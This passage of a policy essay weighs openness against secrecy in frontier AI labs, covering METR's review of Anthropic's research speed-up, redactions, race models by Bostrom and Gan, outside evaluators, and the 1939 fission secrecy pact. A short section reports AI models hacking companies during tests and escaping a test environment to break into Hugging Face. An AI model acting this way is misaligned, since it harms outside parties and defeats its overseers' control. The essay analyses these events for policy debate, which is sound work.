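The same calculation gives 28 per cent for 2014. These estimates are shaky, because the 86 per cent comes from six successes in seven attempts and the 33 per cent from five in fifteen. They also depend on these rates applying to every conference and year.

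A conference can look more open when secretive companies leave it. Suppose 50 of its 100 papers share their code. If companies stop submitting 20 of the papers without code, the proportion with code rises to 62.5 per cent, although nobody is sharing more. But this can't explain most of the trend, since the number of papers at the five conferences grew tenfold, and the number with both code and public data went from roughly 120 in 2014 to about 7,000 in 2024.

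The closed companies can read all of these papers. Like the closed lab in the example with twelve advances, they can keep learning from others while giving little back.

### Have the closed labs slowed down?

Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up, when it should have slowed if secrecy were seriously holding the company back. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

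METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many test results into a single score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other companies do. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

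AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR reached a narrower conclusion, which applied to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may not extend to messier work.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the speed-up. It tentatively guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought Anthropic might have passed an early-warning threshold for automated research by July.

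Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the stated aim, which was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The assessment is more credible than a company's own claim, because METR had seen the evidence and was free to say where its conclusions depended on it. But METR said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other researchers can't suggest a better one without seeing it.

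Anthropic evidently made the redactions because it believes its rivals could speed up by learning what it knows. If it is right, the leading labs are probably still missing useful ideas that other labs have.

### Google's two accounts

By contrast, Google, which is also closed about its best models, reported in October that it had found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026). AI was automating some parts of the work, but people were still involved.

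A few weeks later the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more impressed. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that, in an interview published on 29 November, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He meant that AI systems help scientists design, train, debug and improve the next ones.

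Both accounts could be accurate. If useful ideas become harder to find each year, a lab may need increasing help from AI to keep up its old pace. The situation may also have changed during the autumn. But a company has reason to sound cautious in a safety report and successful in an interview, and it at least had to set out its evidence in the safety report. Kavukcuoglu's remark includes no figure to compare with METR's.

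Comparing the two companies also doesn't show how secrecy affects research. Both are closed and both read everyone else's work, so any difference in their speed must have another cause.

### What the closed labs still get from outside

Closed labs get both papers and trained researchers from outside. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to almost 70 per cent by 2020. These graduates learned to do research at universities, where they usually had to publish. Researchers also move between companies. A contract can stop them taking documents to a new employer, but they still remember which approaches failed at the old one.

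AI companies also share suppliers. They train their models on chips from a small number of designers, often in data centres that other companies own. When a chip designer makes its chips faster or improves the software that runs on them, several competing labs benefit.

Even the AI systems that help with research depend on outsiders' work. Language models learn from published text and code, including decades of AI papers. When a model suggests an experiment to an Anthropic researcher, it may be drawing on work by people who have never had contact with the company.

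METR measured the total speed of Anthropic's progress, which includes all of this help. A simple example shows how much that leaves open. Suppose a lab used to gain twelve advances a year, three from its own research and nine from other people's. It now gains 24:

| | Before | Now, if only the lab's own research sped up | Now, if all research sped up equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances from its own research | 3 | 15 | 6 |
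| Advances from other people's research | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Total | 12 | 24 | 24 |

An outsider who saw only that the lab had gone from gaining 12 advances a year to gaining 24 couldn't tell whether just the lab's own research had sped up or all research had sped up equally. In the first case, the lab could lose all contact with outsiders and still gain 15 advances a year, more than it used to gain with their help. In the second, it would gain only six, half of its old total.

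METR guesses that AI caused most of the speed-up. This makes it somewhat more plausible that Anthropic's own research sped up, because Anthropic can use its best systems before its rivals can. But AI can also help a lab read other people's papers, rewrite their code and test their methods on its own models. Some of the extra speed could therefore come from using outside research more efficiently, and if so, isolation would slow the lab more than before.

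### Could AI agents replace outside colleagues?

An AI agent is a system that can work through a long task by itself, for example by writing a program, running it and correcting the mistakes. A company can run many agents at once. In June 2026 a Google DeepMind team led by Shane Legg published *From AGI to ASI*, a paper about what might happen once AI reaches human ability. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese article about the paper, gives an example in which 1,000 copies of a human-level system grow tenfold every year, reaching 100 million after five years. Legg and colleagues argued that computing power alone could then produce something far more capable than any group of human experts, even if no single copy became cleverer than a person. They also described six obstacles that might prevent this.

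Agents would also be unusually good at sharing skills. Romer pointed out that training a second person costs as much as training the first. But once a company has trained a model, it can run another copy for the price of the computing power. Every copy starts with the skills the first one learned in training, including those that nobody could write down. Copies wouldn't need to learn these skills from each other, whereas the Glasgow physicists needed visits to and from Moscow, spread over a year, before they could match the sapphire measurements.

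Copies of an AI model could still have trouble sharing what they learn after training. If one agent finds out during a task that a certain setting ruins an experiment, the other copies don't automatically get that information. The agent has to pass it on, or the company has to train it into the next model. But the company can keep a full record of what each agent tried, which Collins's laser builders couldn't give their visitors.

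A large internal community of this kind could do much of what outside colleagues do. It could test many approaches, and the company could choose which agents see each other's results. The company could connect some agents in a sparse network like Zollman's ring, or keep teams apart until they had finished, as the black hole researchers did.

### The same model can make the same mistake everywhere

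Copies of one model probably share many of its blind spots, and keeping them apart doesn't change that. Adding more copies doesn't help much either, just as more biopsies with the same stain would not have corrected Palmer's mistake about ulcers.

Suppose a lab asks ten reviewers to look for a flaw in an experiment, and each has a 50 per cent chance of finding it. If their chances are independent, all ten will miss it about once in 1,000 times. Now suppose the reviewers are copies of one model that can't detect 20 per cent of flaws and has a 62.5 per cent chance of finding each of the others. Each copy still finds half of all flaws, but all ten will miss a flaw about 20 per cent of the time. Adding another 990 copies would make almost no difference. One outside reviewer who could find half of the flaws the model can't detect would reduce the proportion missed to about 10 per cent.

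Real agents are unlikely to be quite this similar. A company can give them different instructions, use older models as reviewers, or train several models on different data. It can also download and consult a rival's open-weight model, but then it is relying on outsiders again. How much of an outside community a lab could replace depends on how much its agents' mistakes overlap. The redactions at Anthropic show how hard it is for outsiders to find out such things.

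Shared blind spots do less harm when a test can catch the mistake, as the automatic scoring could in the TopCoder contest. Much of AI research can be tested this way, because a new training method either raises a model's score or doesn't. METR found the speed-up on well-specified tasks, where agents can check their own work most easily. Agents would have more trouble judging whether the test measures the right thing, and LeCun's argument for outside criticism is strongest for questions like this.

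### Agents need experiments

More agents also produce more ideas than a lab can test. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45.

Labour here includes both people and AI. With the same computing power, a lab with ten times as much labour would progress about 3.5 times as fast, and one with 100 times as much only about 12.6 times as fast. Most of the extra agents' effort would be wasted because they would be competing for the same chips.

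This affects how much of Anthropic's speed-up to attribute to AI. A lab would need about 3.5 times as much labour to double its rate of progress through labour alone. But if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power to test their ideas. If it doubled both labour and computing power, progress would also double, and labour would account for only a little over half of the increase. Tadepalli estimates that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. METR had ruled out training compute as the explanation, whereas Tadepalli was counting the computing power that researchers use to test ideas.

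Part of this disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had given it more to test, AI was still the reason for buying them. But a lab that couldn't buy more chips wouldn't get the same benefit from its agents. So an isolated country under export controls might have plenty of AI researchers and too few experiments for them to learn from.

The formula also assumes that agents can partly make up for a shortage of computing power, but they may not be able to. Readers discussed a more extreme case under a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, about how much extra code speeds up research. In that case, a researcher spends half of each week writing code and half on work that AI can't speed up or replace. Even if the coding took no time, the researcher could finish at most twice as many projects. Kwa's colleagues disagreed with some of his assumptions, so METR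 has no settled view on how much extra code helps.

So far there is little sign that Anthropic has hit such a limit. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought Anthropic had already passed the point that its own safety policy calls dramatic acceleration. She noted that if the acceleration compounds, a naive projection leads to superintelligence within a year. That projection assumes that computing power for experiments, or a substitute for it, keeps pace.

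If experiments become the main limit, other people's research will become more valuable to a closed lab, because each published result comes from an experiment that somebody else has already run. If one in ten of a lab's own ideas works, it needs ten experiments on average to find a good one. If 64 per cent of published results hold up, as Coakley and colleagues' rough estimate implies, the lab needs only about 1.6 experiments on average to confirm one. The real saving is smaller, because many published methods won't help a very large model even if they are correct. But a lab would still have to be very confident in its agents, or have a very large number of chips, to give that saving up.

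### Keeping the best models inside

AI companies can restrict exchange further by not selling their best models. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for their own use. On the narrower question of whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, 20 gave a clear view. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release and six gave mixed answers.

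The interviews are better evidence of researchers' reasons than of how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and only 25 agreed, and ten of those 25 came through recommendations and professional contacts.

The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that selling a model helps competitors. Ten researchers mentioned the shortage of computing power. A chip being used to serve customers can't run experiments at the same time. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. At that rate, a company would want to sell access only if customers paid more than ten times what the computing power cost.

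Others thought companies couldn't afford to hold models back. Ten interviewees mentioned financial pressure, and a start-up founder said labs need to raise "another $20 billion every year" and show investors that revenue is growing. Seven expected governments to step in. Researchers might also leak the news, and several people pointed out that AI companies like to boast.

A company can avoid some of this conflict by selling a weaker model. One interviewee expected labs to train a very large model, keep it to themselves, and use it to train the smaller, cheaper models that they sell. The company would still earn money from customers and could use the large model for research.

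Keeping a model internal would also make it harder for rivals to catch up. If OpenAI had not released its first reasoning model, DeepSeek would have had no product to study and might not have known there was anything to copy. A rival that trained its model on answers from a cheaper product would be learning from a weaker model.

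## Would a few closed AI projects be safer than many open ones?

A lab that keeps its best models and methods to itself should be harder for competitors to catch up with. Bostrom thought this could make AI safer, because a developer that is well ahead can slow down without losing its lead. He was concerned with the control problem, which is how to build an AI that does what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to ensure that the people who control a very powerful AI use it for the common good.

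If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in data and computing power. More of them will then be close to the front, and the leader's margin will be smaller. Bostrom argued that a small margin takes away two options the leader might need: pausing, and using a safer system that performs less well.

### Six months of safety work

Some safety work may have to wait until an AI is nearly finished, because the right controls depend on how that particular system works. Bostrom imagined controls that take six months to design, install and test after everything else is working.

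A leader who is nine months ahead can do all six months of safety work with three months to spare. If the leader is only three months ahead, a rival will finish its own system when the safety work is half done. The leader then has to skip the rest or hope that the rival also stops for six months.

The more rivals there are, the less likely it is that they will all stop. Suppose each one has a 10 per cent chance of going ahead without controls, independently of the others. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then 19 per cent with two rivals and 88 per cent with twenty.

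Controls may also make an AI less useful. Bostrom gave the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A leader who started nine months ahead and spent six of them developing controls could use the slow system for three months before a rival launched a fast one. In that time the leader might find controls that slow the AI less, or persuade other developers not to launch unsafe systems, though three months is not long for either.

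Bostrom's argument is mainly about the last stage of the race. Findings published many years earlier will probably have spread by then anyway, so a lab could publish at first and close later. But if it can close whenever it likes, nobody can rely on it to share the final result. OpenAI, which at first presented itself as open, has since closed in this way.

### Do leaders use their lead for safety?

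An AI project that is ahead can slow down, but it still has to choose to. At a briefing reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, said that the models AI companies run internally often haven't been through much safety testing and lack important safeguards.

Serious incidents of this kind happened in 2026. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests run without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI said it had deliberately left its safeguards off for that test.

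Testers have a good reason to switch safeguards off, since they want to know what a model can do without them. But they then need a secure place to run the test, and neither company had one. A closed lab can evidently be careless even when nobody outside it has access to its best models.

In September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. This shows that a leading company will sometimes stop, but OpenAI stopped after something had gone wrong. A company may find it much harder to give up six months because something might go wrong later.

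### Does secrecy keep the lead long and the race small?

The lead also has to be long enough to be useful. Most estimates put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones, two months less than the lead in Bostrom's example. If the leader's closest rivals are other closed labs, its lead is even smaller. But a lab with a strong unreleased model may be further ahead than outsiders can tell.

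Nobody has a good estimate of how much of a closed lab's lead comes from secrecy. Closed labs also have more chips and money than most of their rivals. If secrecy accounts for only one month of a four-month lead, publishing everything would still leave the leader three months ahead, but if it accounts for all four, the lead would disappear.

If AI labs stopped sharing their work, the number of competitors wouldn't fall immediately, but it might over time. Bostrom pointed out that if development were completely closed, each developer would have to make every discovery itself, which would favour large groups. In an open field, a small group could win by adding one last idea to what everyone else had published.

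But AI is far from completely closed. A small company can start from published papers and a downloaded model, even if the leaders release nothing. To keep newcomers out, the leaders would need something besides secrecy, such as control over the chip supply.

### A model in which sharing ends the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reached almost the opposite conclusion from Bostrom. In Gan's economic model, labs slow down if they all share every finding immediately.

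The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, which makes its AI more powerful. It always uses 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win it.

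Slowing AI development leaves more time for safety research, which makes later and more powerful systems less dangerous, but it also means living with each dangerous system for longer. In Gan's main example, the first effect is larger.

Competing labs still go too fast, for two reasons. A lab that slows down is less likely to win the prize. And with three labs, each takes into account only a third of the danger it creates, because the other two bear the rest of the loss.

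Gan measured danger by adding up the monthly risk of catastrophe over the whole period. A competing lab will accept one more month of delay only if the delay reduces this total by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much labs dislike waiting. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, Gan set r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. The first term is then 0.75 per cent and the second is 7.5 per cent, so a lab would wait another month only if doing so reduced the danger by about 8.3 percentage points or more.

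A rule that sets the same research share for every lab should allow another month's delay even if that reduces the danger by only 0.25 points. This is because no lab gets ahead by going faster under such a rule, and the industry takes into account all of the danger it faces.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs compete | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
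| Three labs compete | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs compete | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Immediate sharing would slow the labs as much as the rule for all three would. If they all work from the same findings, a lab that does extra research brings every lab's finishing date forward equally, so it can't improve its chance of winning the prize. Its extra research also adds a third of the danger and saves a third of the time that it would if all three labs did the same, so the lab faces the same trade-off between danger and time as under the rule.

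### How much weight can the model bear?

The percentages are not forecasts, and the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the labs would spend half of their computing power on research. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, the rule still reduces it to about 4 per cent, but there is much less to gain. It is also hard to imagine companies spending less than a thousandth of their computing power on research.

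Whether a slower race would help or harm depends on whether safety research makes steady progress. If it made none, a slower race would only expose people to the danger for longer.

Real labs would also share with some delay. Gan explains that a delay gives the publishing lab a head start of the same length, which restores part of the incentive to race. In the three-lab example, a lab one month ahead of two equally placed rivals would win the prize about 35 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if all three were level. A six-month lead would raise that to about 44 per cent. A short delay might therefore do little harm, but the delays common in academic publishing could preserve much of the incentive to race.

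The model also doesn't include a way to get labs to share. A lab could take everyone else's findings and keep its own secret, as the closed lab did in the example with twelve advances. Gan notes that any research done in private gives labs a reason to speed up again, so somebody would have to check that they were publishing everything.

Foreign rivals are another difficulty, because Gan's three labs are all in one country. Foreign labs can use anything the three publish openly, but may race against them if the three share findings only with each other. The model also defines catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it leaves out the danger that people might misuse what labs publish.

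Bostrom and Gan disagree largely because they assume different kinds of rivals. Gan assumes that all labs are alike: they understand the danger and know that a catastrophe would ruin them, so they slow down once going faster gains them nothing. Bostrom worried about the least careful developer in a large group. A company that thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to slow down under open sharing, and what the others publish will help it go faster.

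In both accounts, one lab would struggle to make the race safe by itself. If one of Gan's three labs cut its research to 0.06 per cent, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would achieve.

### One project instead of several

A government could end the competition between its own labs by merging them. With one lab, Gan's formula gives 0.25 per cent, so a single project would be as willing to slow down as three labs under a common rule. The project could also pause without persuading anyone else in the country.

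Some proposals go further and make the project international. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. If countries could enforce this, it would also solve the problem of foreign rivals. But they would have to detect and stop secret projects, and a country that suspected others of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

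A national project may be meant to speed up AI development rather than slow it down. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race towards human-level AI. Such a project would end the race between American developers by pooling their resources for a race against China.

Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, tentatively argued in 2024 that merging Western AI projects into one would probably be a mistake. A merger would reduce competition between Western companies, but China might respond by speeding up. They also doubted that a single project would be more secure, because it would have fewer places to protect but spies would try harder to get in. Their main objection was that it would give too much power to whoever controlled it.

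Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, made an early argument for openness in AI in 2015, when he said that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom agreed that close competition makes it less likely that one developer will keep all the benefits. When several companies have similar systems, customers can leave one that treats them badly, and a government can turn to another if one refuses to obey the law. If there is only one project, nobody else has a comparable system they could use to resist its leaders.

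Bostrom nevertheless thought that a world with many independent powers could be very dangerous. If it became cheap to engineer a microbe that wrecks the natural environment but remained very expensive to defend against one, a release would become more likely as more groups gained the ability to make it. He therefore saw advantages in a world that could make binding collective decisions, and pointed out that many people could still have a say in them.

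An international project might centralize control of the technology while its members share control of the decisions. But a small group of staff or one host government would have physical control of the computers, so the other members would need some way to stop that group or government from using the AI for itself.

A national project would also weaken outside supervision, because the government would be checking its own work. The independence of American oversight is already in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be independent, to report informally to a White House office. At present the centre at least examines companies that the government doesn't own.

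It is less clear whether one project would make fewer technical mistakes. If its systems all had the same design, they might all share the same flaw. But Bostrom observed that open development could cause this problem too, since labs that can use each other's code have less reason to write their own. Several closed labs might have the most varied designs, although they would also be racing each other.

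### Who checks a closed lab?

Any closed project, whether a company or a government runs it, may become too confident in its own safety. Bostrom thought that developers could fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability. If a model can't write working code, developers find out as soon as they run the code, but a model with a dangerous flaw may behave well for months. Outsiders could correct this bias, but they can see only what a closed lab shows them.

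In September 2026 the leading companies promised to show outsiders more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should be free to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI made a similar promise a few days later. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord, each agreeing to use an independent auditor or evaluator. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the results.

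In private negotiations, however, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

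Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still asking for strict control on 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knew could choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it usually removed only secret details, and that evaluators could tell readers if it had made large cuts.

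The fear of leaks is reasonable, since ideas often spread when researchers change jobs. But a company can use a confidentiality agreement to hide either a trade secret or an embarrassing result, and readers can't tell which it has hidden.

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much the terms can vary:

- In September, METR drafted a summary of its tests of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could then edit the text. METR (2026) disclosed this and signed off on the final version.
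- In October, Anthropic had the right to block or redact a review of its evidence on misaligned behaviour. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, stated that it had removed nothing and that they had not changed their conclusions. But they had seen only Anthropic's own internal report.
- In November, METR had much better access for its study of Anthropic's speed-up, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence.

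In these cases, readers learned the least about the evidence when METR had seen the most of it. That makes sense if the evidence most useful for judging risk is also the most useful to competitors. One of Reuters' sources, who knew about past dealings with the labs, said this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its November work, METR also caught a problem that ordinary readers couldn't have found. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version differed, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. Using the private data, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's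 main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

The public sentence was probably true, but it was misleading. A reader might have imagined a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have guessed that Anthropic thought the speed-up might have passed two. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, though it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

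METR found the discrepancy and was able to publish it, which is evidence that outside review works. It is also evidence that a closed lab's own account isn't enough, even when the lab is unusually forthcoming. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for voluntarily disclosing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information, but said his favourable view assumed the company had not silently left out the worst of it.

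Better access would not settle whether people can trust the evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and Anthropic is paying its first embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI company Faculty. Critics have attacked other evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement whose members include many people worried about AI (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, writes that few people trust either the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. In September Geoffrey Hinton backed a letter setting out conditions for outside experts to work in the labs, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

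### Sharing safety work but not capability work

Labs can publish some kinds of research and withhold others. Bostrom favoured openness about safety methods, risks, goals and governance, as long as it didn't reveal too much about how to build a more powerful AI. If one lab finds a better way to detect when a model is deceiving people, the public is safer when every lab uses it, and the lab that found it may lose very little of its lead by publishing it.

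Researchers outside the companies might also be especially good at safety research. They have less money at stake in a particular model, so they have less reason to overlook its faults. Bostrom thought that they and their funders might care more about safety because it benefits everyone.

Labs may respond to better safety methods by taking more risks. Suppose safety research in Gan's model becomes 25 per cent more productive. If the labs kept putting 50 per cent of their computing power into capability research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. Instead they raise that share to 61 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66 per cent. This cancels about a quarter of the benefit, but sharing safety methods would still be worthwhile.

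A bigger practical problem is that many methods improve both safety and capability. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it less likely to produce something harmful, but also better at following instructions and so more useful to customers. A lab that publishes an improvement to this training helps its rivals make their models more capable as well as safer.

Evidence about risk can also reveal how to make AI more capable. Suppose a lab finds that a change to its training makes its models improve 30 per cent faster. The public should know that AI is speeding up, but a competitor would want to know what the change was. The lab could publish the 30 per cent figure without the method, but then outsiders couldn't judge whether the figure was right, and competitors would still learn that there was a method to look for.

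METR partly addressed this by describing what it had to leave out. It listed the important kinds of evidence it had seen and marked which it could discuss. Readers could then see where they had to take METR's word, although METR said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret information.

A lab could also let outside safety researchers read its private findings under a contract that restricts what they publish and where they work next. This would keep their research relevant to the most advanced systems. But many academics need to publish to advance their careers, so they might not accept the terms. Every extra reader also makes a leak more likely.

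Somebody with legal power could check the redactions. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and its other evidence. Officials could then see whether the company had removed a valuable method or an inconvenient fact, without showing either to its rivals. This would work only if the officials were independent and had enough technical knowledge to tell the difference.

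The leading companies could also agree on what to share. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed jointly creating a standards body. Such agreements are easier when there are only a few leading labs, which is a point in favour of concentration. But competition law restricts what rivals can agree on. Gan thinks that safety standards and limits on the pace of research should be treated differently from agreements on prices or output, though the model doesn't prove that exempting such standards and limits from competition law would be harmless.

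## Does keeping dangerous findings secret work?

Besides competition, researchers may withhold a finding because somebody might use it to cause harm. Bostrom used the term *information hazard* for a risk that arises from true information becoming known. Such a finding is worth keeping secret if the secret lasts until people can defend themselves or the danger has passed, without holding up too much useful research in the meantime.

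### The physicists' pact of 1939

In early 1939, physicists learned that uranium atoms can split, a process called fission. If each split caused more, the chain reaction might release enough energy for a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had been worrying about chain reactions since 1933. He wanted nuclear physicists in friendly countries to share dangerous results only with each other.

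In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart uses private papers and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's first appeal with "Nuts!" But in March he agreed to go along with the majority, and the Columbia group asked a journal to hold back the group's papers. Prominent British physicists offered their support, as did Niels Bohr, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. Under the plan, authors would still send their papers to journals, which would record the date without printing them, so nobody would lose credit for being first.

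The pact could work only if every leading laboratory joined, and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join in early April. On 22 April the group published an estimate that convinced many physicists a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany sent two separate letters to the authorities, and a British physicist decided to warn his government. The attempt at secrecy had lasted a few weeks, and its failure helped start official research programmes on both sides of the coming war.

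Smyth's official American account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributed Joliot's refusal to a single letter that an American journal had published before everyone had joined the pact. Weart found more reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and his group thought a bomb was many years away. They wanted to develop nuclear power and might have had trouble raising money if someone else published first. They also knew of the pact only through two refugees with little standing at Columbia, and an American news release had wrongly reported that a laboratory in Washington had already made their discovery. Weart's account is more convincing because Joliot's telegram mentioned the news release. A promise to record dates was evidently not enough to reassure people who didn't trust everyone else to keep quiet.

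### Silence in 1940

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but Americans kept publishing. Szilard withheld one of his papers in February 1940 and persuaded a few colleagues to do the same. In June, two Berkeley physicists published a result without noticing that it was relevant to weapons, and scientists as far away as Britain protested.

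Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee approved the harmless papers and held back the rest, promising to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within a few weeks it controlled everything American physicists published on the subject. The system was voluntary, and Smyth judged it very successful. France was falling to the Germans at the time, which made physicists much more willing to cooperate than they had been a year earlier.

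The silence may have hurt the German programme. Fermi and a colleague had found that graphite would work in a reactor, and they kept the measurement secret. German physicists measured graphite later in 1940, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart thought publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That seems possible but unlikely, because Germany never put anything like the American money and labour into a bomb.

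Secrecy also misled allies. French physicists who had escaped to England were committed to the rare material too, and the British followed their lead. Nor could secrecy stop people from reaching the same conclusion separately. Weart lists four major findings from 1939 and 1940 that went unpublished. Groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had each reached the first, that a reactor was possible in principle.

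### The missing papers

In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium sometimes splits by itself. Two years later, while serving in the Soviet forces, he came across some recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared, concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume. In a quotation on the bookseller Ptak's blog, Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's scientific head, recalls that American silence about Flerov's discovery helped convince the Soviets that work on a bomb was under way.

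Flerov was right, but his letter probably mattered less than the story suggests. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that nobody knows whether Stalin saw it. Soviet intelligence had also learned of the British and American efforts before he wrote it, shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies*. An archive's summary of a letter by Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, credits both scientists and intelligence reports with prompting the small Soviet programme that began in late 1942 or early 1943.

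Even so, Flerov's reasoning points to a weakness in this kind of secrecy. If researchers have been publishing for years and suddenly stop, a knowledgeable reader can tell that they have found something important. A group that never published its work leaves no such gap.

### Fast, secret and not isolated

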